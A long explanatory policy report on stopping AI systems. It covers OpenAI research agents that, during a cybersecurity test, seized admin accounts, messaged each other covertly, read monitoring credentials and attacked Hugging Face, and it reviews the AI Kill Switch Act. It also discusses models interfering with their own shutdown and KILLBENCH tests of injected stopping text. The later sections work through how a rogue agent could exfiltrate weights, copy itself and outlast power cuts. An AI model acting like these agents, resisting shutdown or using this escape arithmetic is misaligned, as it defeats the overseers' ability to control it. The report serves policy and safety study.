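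OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network. Its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced some of them after the attack. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible.

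OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a shutdown in stages:

- On 19 and 20 July, staff stopped the tests that were running and blocked new ones. They removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used to exchange messages, and cut the research environment's outgoing network access.
- By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of unreleased research models behind most of the attack, and had locked down the weights.
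- On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference of the main model and of others derived from it.
- On 29 July, it shut down one more version from the same family, which staff had since found still handling a little traffic.

OpenAI also paused other advanced models in its research clusters if they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It moved the affected versions to restricted storage and removed the copies that researchers normally used, but it did not announce that it had deleted any weights.

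### Where the time went

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring alert, 27 June | Attack on Hugging Face begins, 11 July | 14 days |
| Agents regain internet access, 8 July | Alert that led to the stop, 19 July | 11½ days |
| That alert, 12:03 UTC | Staff begin stopping the tests, 17:37 UTC | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Staff begin stopping the tests, 19 July | Last version shut down, 29 July | 10 days |

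In a letter published by the Office of Representative Casar, members of Congress complained that OpenAI "failed to detect" the incident for several days. OpenAI did miss the attack on Hugging Face for that long, but it had seen earlier signs of trouble. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent leaving messages for others and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. After the alert on 27 June, responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity test, and the staff on call advised that they did not need to stop it.

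On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared server. The responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time how significant the communication between agents was.

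The longest delay therefore came from staff not recognising these signs as a reason to stop. Agents in a cybersecurity test are supposed to break into systems, which helps explain why staff mistook a real intrusion for part of the exercise.

The stop began within hours of the last alert, but while staff investigated, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including the monitoring tool's credentials, and gained full control of one of the machines running their test environment. OpenAI's later review of the models' behaviour found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers, but agents trying to avoid being stopped might have used the monitoring tool's credentials to interfere with it.

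The ten days after the stop began are also a warning that an order to shut down a model can reach only the copies the company knows are running. Research versions are easy to lose track of because they have no customers to complain when they stop.

### Stopping by default

OpenAI now pages its safety, security and research teams if its monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. As a fail-safe, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

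The same rule would probably have stopped the tests on 27 June, because the activity staff found was real. On 19 July, it would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring, which examines the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. The company made that estimate knowing what the attack looked like, so the monitoring may not do as well against the next one.

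The monitoring is expensive. In August OpenAI put its cost at about 20% of the computing power used by the models it watches.

OpenAI is also building tools that can halt tests across the company by type of agent or task, and end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert. Its eventual aim is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that OpenAI described this work in a letter to two House Democrats on 2 September but did not give them the incident logs.

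Automatic shutdown suits research better than services that hospitals or banks depend on, because a false alarm in research does little more than interrupt an experiment. It cannot help when the monitoring misses something. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. Half of the attacks went undetected all ten times, and only eight were caught every time. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so they are not a fair sample of what agents normally do, but they are closer to what an agent trying to hide might do.

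### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A month before the attack, the US government had caused the withdrawal of a model already in public use. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and the more tightly controlled Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

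Neither model had gone out of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Their method let the model find security flaws in software and demonstrate how to exploit them.

The government's order, prompted by a security concern, restricted only foreign nationals. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to the models, including Americans'.

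The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds the interruption down to two weeks, while DW rounds it up to about three. Anthropic could restore the service so quickly because it still had the weights and only needed to let users back in.

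Export controls were a poor fit for the order because they govern who may receive a technology and were not written as a procedure for switching off a product. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of such controls. In a statement quoted by EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Senators asked the administration in August what standards it uses to decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, in a letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026).

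### Companies and models under the Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July as H.R. 9917. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems whose developers used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that offers such a system to others, for example through an API, if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

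GPT-4 would fall below the first threshold and Gemini Ultra would exceed it, based on the reported training costs given earlier, though estimates based on cloud prices could differ. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can also qualify, because the definition includes operators of systems that incorporate one.

The revenue threshold excludes companies in their first year of sales, however capable their models are, and developers who publish open weights but earn little from them. The Act separately exempts companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the Act becoming law and every year after that. Those updates could close some of these gaps, but DHS would have to consider the burden on small businesses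 as well as what the models can do and how developers release them.

### Four abilities and a range of milder measures

Within the same 90 days, DHS would have to issue rules requiring each company to be able to do four things:

1. Stop inference, so that the model no longer produces output.
2. End users' access to the model.
3. Suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or DHS considers a risk.
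4. Shut the model down.

The bill does not define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference. The difference could matter for agents, because none of the four abilities clearly covers a harness that runs on the customer's own machine and could switch to another company's model.

The third ability is the most precise, and something like it might have spared Anthropic's American users in June. But it helps only once someone has identified the accounts to suspend, and Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign.

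DHS would also have to consider requiring graduated measures when there is credible evidence of danger. The company might slow the model down, limit its users or computing power, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it, or shut it down completely. It might also move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. This last measure could make officials more willing to stop a dangerous model, if the company keeps the earlier version ready and has checked that it works.

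Some companies already sell controls of this kind. Axios describes one from MuleSoft, which is owned by the software company Salesforce. It lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the agent's credentials. Salesforce claims that the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios reports no independent test.

This part of the Act is weakened by requiring DHS only to "consider" the graduated measures and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. DHS could do so and still write rules that require only the four basic abilities. It would have 90 days to make the ability to shut a model down compulsory, and 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to do it.

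### An order to shut down

DHS could order a company to act only after determining, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Act lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a model down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
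- a model's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last category includes a model that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission. All four categories exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses.

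The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must carry it out as soon as practicable, tell users how it affects them, and confirm to DHS that it has complied. DHS must then verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site or the system's records, and report to Congress on what it ordered and why.

The company must also preserve the model's weights and operating records, so a shutdown under the Act does not delete the model. Investigators would keep their evidence, and the company could restart the model if the order was a mistake, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. This requirement is almost the opposite of the order to delete models in the Everalbum case. But preserved weights can still be stolen or restarted without permission, and the Act contains no rules for storing them. OpenAI's restricted storage is a reasonable example of what such rules might require.

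A company that objects has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If DHS does not answer within five days, the request fails. The model could therefore be off for a week before the request is decided. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. Keeping the model off during appeals is a reasonable way to stop a dangerous agent, because a right to delay the order would defeat its purpose, but the Act offers no compensation if DHS is wrong.

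### Penalties

A company that broke the rules would face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it defied an order. DHS would have to consider how serious the violation was, whether the company had acted in good faith and whether it had reported the problem itself.

The larger penalty would hurt a small company far more than a large one. At $500 million a year, the lowest revenue the Act covers, a model earns about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty is nearly 15 times what the company would lose by obeying. Above $7.3 billion a year, a company would lose more revenue by shutting its model down completely than it would pay for refusing. Refusing would still be risky because DHS could refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to compel the company to act.

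Another clause could weaken the Act in an emergency. If a technical defect causes a violation and the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it, the Act treats the violation as if it had not happened. This is sensible for a faulty report, but it seems to apply equally to a shutdown mechanism that fails after DHS has ordered a stop. The company might then avoid any penalty by repairing the mechanism four weeks later.

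### Whether the Act would have applied in July

The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), claims that the bill addresses the problems behind both the OpenAI incident and the Fable 5 suspension. The bill's text gives reason to doubt both claims. The copy on Lieu's website is time-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the drafters cannot have had the incident in mind.

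The first difficulty is that the Act may not cover the research model to which OpenAI attributes most of the attack. OpenAI never intended to release that model, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) takes the Act to cover only systems that a company offers to others. However, the Act puts the requirement to offer a system to others in its definition of a company, while its definition of a system mentions only the cost of the computing power. DHS could therefore argue that OpenAI falls under the Act because of its commercial models, and that the Act then covers its expensive research models too. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part in the attack, though in a test version with weaker safeguards.

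The exclusion of structured testing is a greater obstacle. The exclusion is reasonable because developers deliberately test whether models will resist shutdown, and they might test less if every alarming result could lead to a government order. The July attack began in such a test, so the exclusion might cover it. But DHS could argue that the incident stopped being a test once the agents reached Hugging Face's servers, which were never part of OpenAI's controlled environment. A court might accept either reading. Congress could settle this by limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment.

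If the Act applied, the attack would most likely count as a loss of control, because the agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions. Nobody died, and OpenAI and Hugging Face have not published a damage figure close to $100 million.

Even then, an order would have come too late. The attack was over by 13 July, and OpenAI was already stopping its tests before it knew about the connection with Hugging Face. The incident lasted three days, and the Act would have given OpenAI 15 days to report it. The Act would not have required the monitoring that might have led to an earlier stop, and OpenAI already had enough control over its servers to stop the agents once it decided to.

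The Act fits the Fable 5 case no better. Amazon's researchers had shown that someone could misuse the model, but DHS could not issue an order until a covered incident had occurred. The Commerce Department would probably have used export controls again, which the Act does not prevent. The Act would be more useful if a company were unable or unwilling to stop its model, which has not happened yet.

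### Forged orders and sabotage

Under the Act, sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction causes a covered incident, whether the saboteur is an employee, a hacker or the model itself, but forging an instruction does not, because a forged instruction is not lawful. A hacker who switched off a major model with a forged instruction would fall under ordinary computer-crime law, but DHS would gain no powers under the Act unless the model's own conduct caused the damage.

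The Act also does not require DHS to sign its orders, or companies to verify them, keep the shutdown mechanism on separate machines or rehearse its use. The heavy daily penalty and an appeal that does not suspend the order both encourage a company to obey quickly, which makes a convincing forgery more dangerous. The duty to confirm compliance offers some protection, since DHS would soon learn that a company had obeyed a forged order, but only after the model was already off.

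CISA could fill these gaps in its rules or its voluntary standards. It has studied Triton, so it knows how attackers can use a shutdown system for their own purposes. Congress could also add a sentence or two requiring digital signatures and regular tests, without prescribing one design for every company.

### Laws and bills elsewhere

California came close to requiring a shutdown mechanism in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. Before training a very large model, developers would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which included stopping the training itself and every copy they controlled. The bill would thus have covered unreleased models more clearly than the Kill Switch Act does. It would also have required developers to protect the model against unauthorised access.

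OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and argued for federal action instead, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. The Kill Switch Act is open to the same objection because of its $100 million threshold.

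Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026, when he ordered a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide and study a kill switch for advanced systems, The Indian Express reports. The order does not yet require any company to build one.

US Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed an AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to build in a way for people to shut their systems down in an emergency. According to ITPro, an attempt to pass the bill by a fast-track procedure failed on 16 September. A few senators can prevent quick passage under that procedure, so the failure is weak evidence of how the whole Senate would vote. Tom Kean Jr, also a Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name eight days after that attempt.

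The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Mike Lawler and Josh Gottheimer, is closer to the problem OpenAI had. It would direct NIST, the government's standards institute, to develop guidelines for tracking agents, identifying who built and operates them, monitoring them in real time and revoking their access. The guidelines wouldn't require anyone to stop an agent, but they could help a company or its victim work out sooner whose agents were involved.

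The European Union's AI Act has two relevant provisions. Article 14 will require providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts the system in a safe state. This is an ordinary operator's control and gives the government no power to order a stop.

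According to The Next Web, Article 93 took effect on 2 August 2026 and lets the European Commission order a company to limit the availability of a general-purpose model in the EU, take it off the market or recall it. This power goes further than the American bill in one respect, because it does not depend on a list of incidents. But withdrawing a model from the market does not necessarily stop the developer from running it internally. It is also unclear whether Europe's duty to report serious incidents covers a research model that OpenAI never placed on the market, so the EU may have much the same gap as the American bill.

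### Support, criticism and prospects

Supporters of the Kill Switch Act argue that a company should have to prove, before an emergency happens, that it can stop a powerful system. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says no current law guarantees this. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the requirement to the brakes that let people drive cars fast, and expects customers to prefer AI they know someone can stop. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. People who support the general idea might still disagree about who should give the shutdown order or what should count as an emergency.

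The bill's supporters fear that AI developers are not prepared to shut down their systems, and many organisations that use AI are not prepared either. ITPro reports that in a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79% said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. The Act would do little for most of these organisations directly, because it applies only to companies with large revenues from very expensive models.

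Bill Gates wants legislators to require monitoring instead. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI systems cannot yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist being shut down, and that the debate shows how little some people understand the technology. His first point is only half right, because OpenAI's agents did take control of other companies' computers, although people could still stop them. The July timeline supports his preference for monitoring, but a monitoring rule would be of little use without a reliable way to act on an alert, so the two proposals belong together.

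Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point doubts that anyone could shut AI down completely, because it runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres, and someone would first have to find all of it. Her objection is stronger against a national off switch than against the Act, which requires each company to stop only its own systems. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks a kill switch would not make AI secure by itself, but would set a minimum standard that customers could check without relying on a vendor's word.

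President Trump has spoken as if stopping a dangerous AI would be simple. Axios quotes him as saying "We'll have a little gear," and then "Boom." His administration has been willing to restrict particular models. It used export controls against Anthropic, and DW reports that it also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This is some evidence that he would accept a power to stop AI systems, but he might not sign a law that limits when he can use it.

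By late November the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers and he will hold their fourth-highest post in the House. Before the election Trump threatened to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. The bill has a Republican co-sponsor, which may help, but overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber.

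Congress also has to decide how far states may set their own AI rules. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would stop states from adding requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan proposed in November to let states keep stricter rules, and Lieu also wants federal law to set only a minimum. If Congress agrees with them, California could still adopt the stronger duties that its governor rejected in 2024, including a shutdown requirement for unreleased models.

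## Stopping a system its developer can no longer reach

A shutdown order works only if the company that receives it controls the servers running the model. Some developers license their weights to customers who run them on other machines, and a thief or an agent could copy the weights somewhere new. In October 2026 Colgan and colleagues at Brown University examined how US authorities could stop such a system and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut off its electricity fast enough.

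### An agent on leased servers

In the main scenario, a medium-sized firm licenses closed weights from a developer and fine-tunes them into an agent for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, a building where many companies keep their servers. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or the servers.

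Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments it calls consulting fees. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can access. It also feeds the firm false logs that show nothing wrong.

Colgan and colleagues invented this scenario and designed it so that the easier ways of stopping the agent would fail. They made the agent only moderately dangerous because officials facing a threat to civilisation might disregard the legal obstacles. Parts of the scenario resemble real events. OpenAI's agents created their own administrator accounts in July and read the monitoring tool's credentials.

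The paper arranges the possible responses as a ladder, from the most precise to the least:

| Step | Who acts | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system | Developer or the firm running it | The agent hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud company | The agent has credentials that nobody knows about |
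| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on servers the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the site | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Compel others to disconnect it from the internet | Network companies and the data-centre operator | One missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
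| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

A single cause could defeat all six steps, as it could with a refinery's voting controllers. An agent that falsifies its logs can prevent every later step, because nobody knows there is anything to stop. It could also deceive or coerce the people who would give the order, or compromise the computers that would carry it out. Colgan and colleagues therefore treat a failure of all the earlier steps as something a hostile system would try to arrange, rather than as a coincidence.

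They identify five ways in which an order to cut the power could fail, including trouble finding the servers, backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Finding the servers is hard partly because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so many small sites could host it. Investigators could trace the agent's internet address, but the agent may be relaying its traffic through machines it has broken into. In this scenario the money might be easier to follow, since the payments could lead investigators to the firm, and the firm's bills would lead them to the data centre.

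If the companies involved do not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues expect the courts to be the realistic way to get a system shut down. They complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. H.R. 9917, for example, would let the government give the developer an order that it could not carry out in this situation.

### Cutting the power

When a data centre loses its grid connection, batteries normally take over at once and keep the servers running until diesel generators start. In Virginia, about 70 data centres left the grid in July 2024 after a high-voltage line failed, and about 40 did the same in February 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in alchristie's *The Tail Wagging the Dog*. These may be the two examples of switching to backup power that Colgan and colleagues give.

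The data centres in Virginia disconnected themselves to protect their equipment from the disturbance. Each time, the grid lost less than 2,000 megawatts of demand, but its operator still had to reduce supply quickly. The operator said that neither event was an emergency, but it worried about a loss of 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts. A government that did not know which data centre held the agent could endanger the grid by cutting off a whole cluster. The agent would meanwhile keep running on power from diesel generators.

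Officials are also starting to ask data centres to run without the grid. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their generators and leave more electricity for air conditioning, as Hale (2026) reports in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*. Many sites store enough diesel for a day or two and can order more. A trillion-parameter model takes about 27 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit link, so an agent with a day of diesel could send out more than 50 copies if it had somewhere to send them. Some AI data centres have their own gas turbines and may not need the grid.

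Cutting the power inside the building avoids this problem, because someone can also disconnect the servers from the generators and batteries. Many server rooms have an emergency button for this, mainly for use in a fire, but some operators prefer not to install one because people have pressed such buttons by accident. Officials who know the address would usually do better to send someone there with a court order than to call the electricity company.

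### Text written to stop an agent

Someone who cannot reach the servers may still control something the agent reads. An internal kill switch is a change to the agent itself, such as its weights, its instructions or the software that runs it. An external kill switch is a signal in the agent's surroundings, such as text that the owner of a web page adds to it. This kind of switch exploits the same weakness as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

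In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) built KILLBENCH, a set of tests for whether text on a web page can stop an AI agent. They gave web-browsing agents 550 requests for harmful tasks on simulated websites, such as collecting personal data or looking for security flaws. They disguised the requests with ten known methods of getting round a model's refusals. The second page each agent opened contained text meant to stop it, and the researchers recorded whether the agent stopped at once, stopped later or finished the task.

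They compared four texts:

- a false command that appeared to come from the company running the agent
- a legal notice that cited real computer-crime laws
- a "learned" text, which an automated search had selected after trying many candidates on other models
- a meaningless string of characters, chosen using the gradients of a small open-weight model.

The table gives the share of agents that stopped as soon as they saw the text, excluding those that had already refused the task. In the last two columns, the agents' own instructions were to ignore such messages.

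| Model | False command | Learned text | False command, agent forewarned | Learned text, agent forewarned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.6% | 82.8% | 20.2% | 18.5% |
| Grok-4.3 | 89.4% | 74.4% | 6.3% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 44.9% | 47.8% | 4.0% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20.4% | 22.4% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

The last two columns matter most against a criminal, who can add a line of instructions as soon as the method becomes known. The model, which the criminal also chooses, matters almost as much. The legal notice stopped 73.5% of ordinary GPT-5.2 agents but only 3.1% of Gemma agents. Against a version of Qwen with its safety training removed, the notice stopped 0.2% of agents, but the learned text stopped 39.5%. The meaningless string stopped an average of only 3.7% of agents across all the tests.

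Even these figures are optimistic. Every agent that reached the second page saw the text, whereas a real agent might never open the right page or might read only part of it. Each figure also comes from a single run. An agent that abandons its task has not shut down, since its operator can restart it with different instructions. And if ten agents each had an independent 82.8% chance of stopping, the chance that all ten would stop is only about 15%.

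### Using the same text against defenders

Lee and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 agents 250 harmless tasks. The agents completed 78.7% of them without any stopping text, 22.0% when a page contained the learned text, 1.6% with the legal notice and 0.8% with the false command. The text stops agents largely because they have read it, whether or not they are doing anything wrong. The researchers suggest that a website's owner could limit the damage by placing the text only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or bulk downloads.

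An attacker could use such text to disable a defender's agents. If an intruder planted stopping text in a log like the one Hugging Face's staff used a model to analyse in July, the defender's model might abandon the investigation. KILLBENCH tested only web pages, so its percentages may not apply to logs, but the weakness is similar.

The obvious defence is to make agents ignore orders in the material they read and obey only those sent through a separate, authenticated channel. That would protect the defender's agents, but it would also make the external kill switch useless against any agent with the same protection. Lee and colleagues regard the kill switch text as a stopgap until websites have an authenticated way to state rules that agents must follow. Reputable companies might adopt such a system, but criminals would have no reason to.

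### Why a system might accept being switched off

An external kill switch depends on the agent's cooperation, and so does any shutdown mechanism that a capable agent could disable. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell published the off-switch game, a mathematical model of when an agent would have reason to cooperate.

Suppose a system is considering an action that is worth U to a person, but does not know U. If it acts at once, the expected value is E[U], the average over the possible values of U. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. It can also propose the action and leave the switch to the person, who will allow the action if U is positive and turn the system off otherwise. Deferring is then worth E[max(U, 0)], and the gain from deferring over the better of the other two choices is

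E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the value of an action, U, is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average, so a system that could not defer to a person would switch itself off and get 0. If it defers, the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, a gain of 6 over switching off. If the system is certain that U is +10, acting and deferring are both worth 10, so it gains nothing by deferring and has no reason to keep the switch working.

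This result depends on four assumptions: the system's only aim is to benefit the person, the person knows what U is, the person chooses rationally, and asking has no drawbacks. If the person instead chooses wrongly with probability *e*, deferring in the example is worth 6 − 14*e*, which is still better than switching off as long as *e* is below 43%. If a more confident system assigns a probability of 0.9 to +10 and 0.1 to −20, acting at once is worth 7 and deferring is worth 9 − 11*e*, so the system should defer only if *e* is below 18%. Even a well-meaning system therefore has the least reason to accept a shutdown when it is confident in its own judgment and doubts that of its operators.

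A system pursuing something other than the person's benefit has a reason to resist being shut down. Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if someone has switched it off. *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2024) explains that a system needs neither a survival instinct nor consciousness to have this reason, because continuing to operate helps with almost any goal. In tests, models have interfered with their own shutdown, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) takes this as evidence that loss of control is an urgent problem.

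Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, doubts that it is enough for an AI system to defer to people, because they may misjudge the system or be tempted to keep a profitable one running. He considers making shutdown the system's main goal and useful work its second. The developer would make the shutdown button hard to reach, so that an ordinary system would do the work but a dangerously capable one could reach the button and turn itself off. For example, visiting a particular public website could trigger the shutdown, so a system that gained unrestricted internet access would visit the site and shut down.

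Conitzer calls the idea unorthodox and lists many ways it could fail. The system might cause damage to make sure it stays off, or its owner might restart it with the button further out of reach. The website would also be a target for sabotage. Anyone who found the address could shut the system down unless the site could distinguish the system's visit from a stranger's.

### What a copy needs

A system that resists shutdown might try to copy itself elsewhere. According to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*, it would quickly spread across all the servers it could reach, and stopping it might require shutting down large parts of the internet. But the forum post *there may be powerful ai safety levers in the energy sector* points out that the most advanced AI still depends on large, visible infrastructure. Which is right depends on what the system copies and what it needs to run the copy.

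An agent can easily copy its harness, which may be a few dozen lines of code. If the copies still send requests to the developer's servers, the developer can stop them all by blocking the account or shutting down the model. To escape the developer's control, the agent must also take the weights or use an open-weight model. Taking the weights requires permission to read them and a connection that can carry terabytes without anyone noticing. An agent that reaches its model only through an API has neither. The agent in the Brown scenario could take the weights more easily, because they are on the firm's leased servers.

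The copy then needs suitable hardware. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a 2-terabyte model needs at least 15 of them for the weights alone, and in practice probably two servers with eight chips each. If each chip costs $3 an hour to rent, one copy costs about $35,000 a month. Compressing the weights to a quarter would let the model fit on one server and halve the cost. The agent would need a payment method and an account that passes the cloud company's checks, or it would have to steal computing power from an owner who might notice that 16 chips were in use.

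How fast the copies spread then matters more than whether copying is possible. Suppose each copy sets up a new one every ten days, and defenders find and stop a copy after five days on average. Each copy would then produce half a successor on average, and a hundred copies would lead to about a hundred more in total before they died out. If defenders took 20 days, each copy would produce two successors and the number would keep doubling. Colgan and colleagues similarly expect cutting the power to fail if an agent can re-establish itself faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order.

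Home computers are much harder to find and switch off than data centres, but they are poor hosts for a large model. A good gaming card has 24 gigabytes of memory, so spreading 2 terabytes of weights over such cards would take 84 computers. If each token had to pass through all of them in turn, with a 20-millisecond delay between computers, the model would produce a token every 1.7 seconds and take about 37 minutes to write a thousand words. A small model that fits on one card avoids this delay. The systems that can hide most easily are therefore usually less capable, although small models keep improving.

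Copying is a strong objection to any plan that targets a single building or company. Broader plans can still work, because the copies need chips, accounts and money, and defenders can cut off all three. The copies would be much harder to stop if a very capable model could run on one ordinary computer, or if a government or criminal group supplied them with hardware.

### Stopping copies around the world

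If copies of an AI system were already running in many countries, nobody could visit every building to shut them down. In RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), which he describes as a preliminary exploration, Michael Vermeer examined three ways of acting on all the copies at once. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), he found that none was reliable and that all would cause severe collateral damage and be very hard to carry out.

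Counter-AI software would be a specialised AI system that finds the rogue one and disables it, or competes with it for computing power. In principle, it is the most selective of the three methods. To work, it would have to enter millions of computers without their owners' permission, and a mistake could disable hospitals or power stations. It would also have to be better than the rogue system at breaking into computers and avoiding removal, so defenders who built it might then have trouble stopping it.

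A global internet shutdown would separate the copies from each other and from their victims. But the internet consists of tens of thousands of independently run networks, built to send traffic around broken links, so cutting some cables would not be enough. Governments and companies in nearly every country would have to cooperate. During the shutdown, payments, deliveries and emergency services would fail, and defenders would lose the network they use to coordinate. A copy in a data centre with power would keep running and could resume its work when the connection returned.

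The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which a nuclear weapon produces when it explodes far above the ground. The pulse can damage electronics and power lines over a very wide area. In 1962, a US test called Starfish Prime, about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, unintentionally put out streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,450 kilometres away.

Even so, a single pulse would not be global. It reaches only places with a direct line to the explosion. With the Earth's radius R at 6,371 kilometres and a height h of 400 kilometres, the share of the Earth's surface in view is

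h / (2(R + h)) = 400 / 13,542

or about 3%. At least 34 explosions would be needed to reach the whole surface, even if their areas fitted together without overlapping. The effect also varies within each area, and a shielded data centre might survive. The pulses would disable water pumps, hospitals and much of the electricity grid, and Deep News reports that they could provoke nuclear retaliation. A backup of the weights on an unplugged drive would probably survive, so people would still have to find it afterwards.

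It is hard to imagine an AI incident in which a series of nuclear explosions would do less harm than the system they were meant to stop. Shutting down the internet in one country or network is more plausible, but it helps only while the system's copies are still concentrated there. Gruetzemacher separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second kind, he recommends investing immediately in resilience to limit what an AI system could attack.

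### What governments would have to prepare

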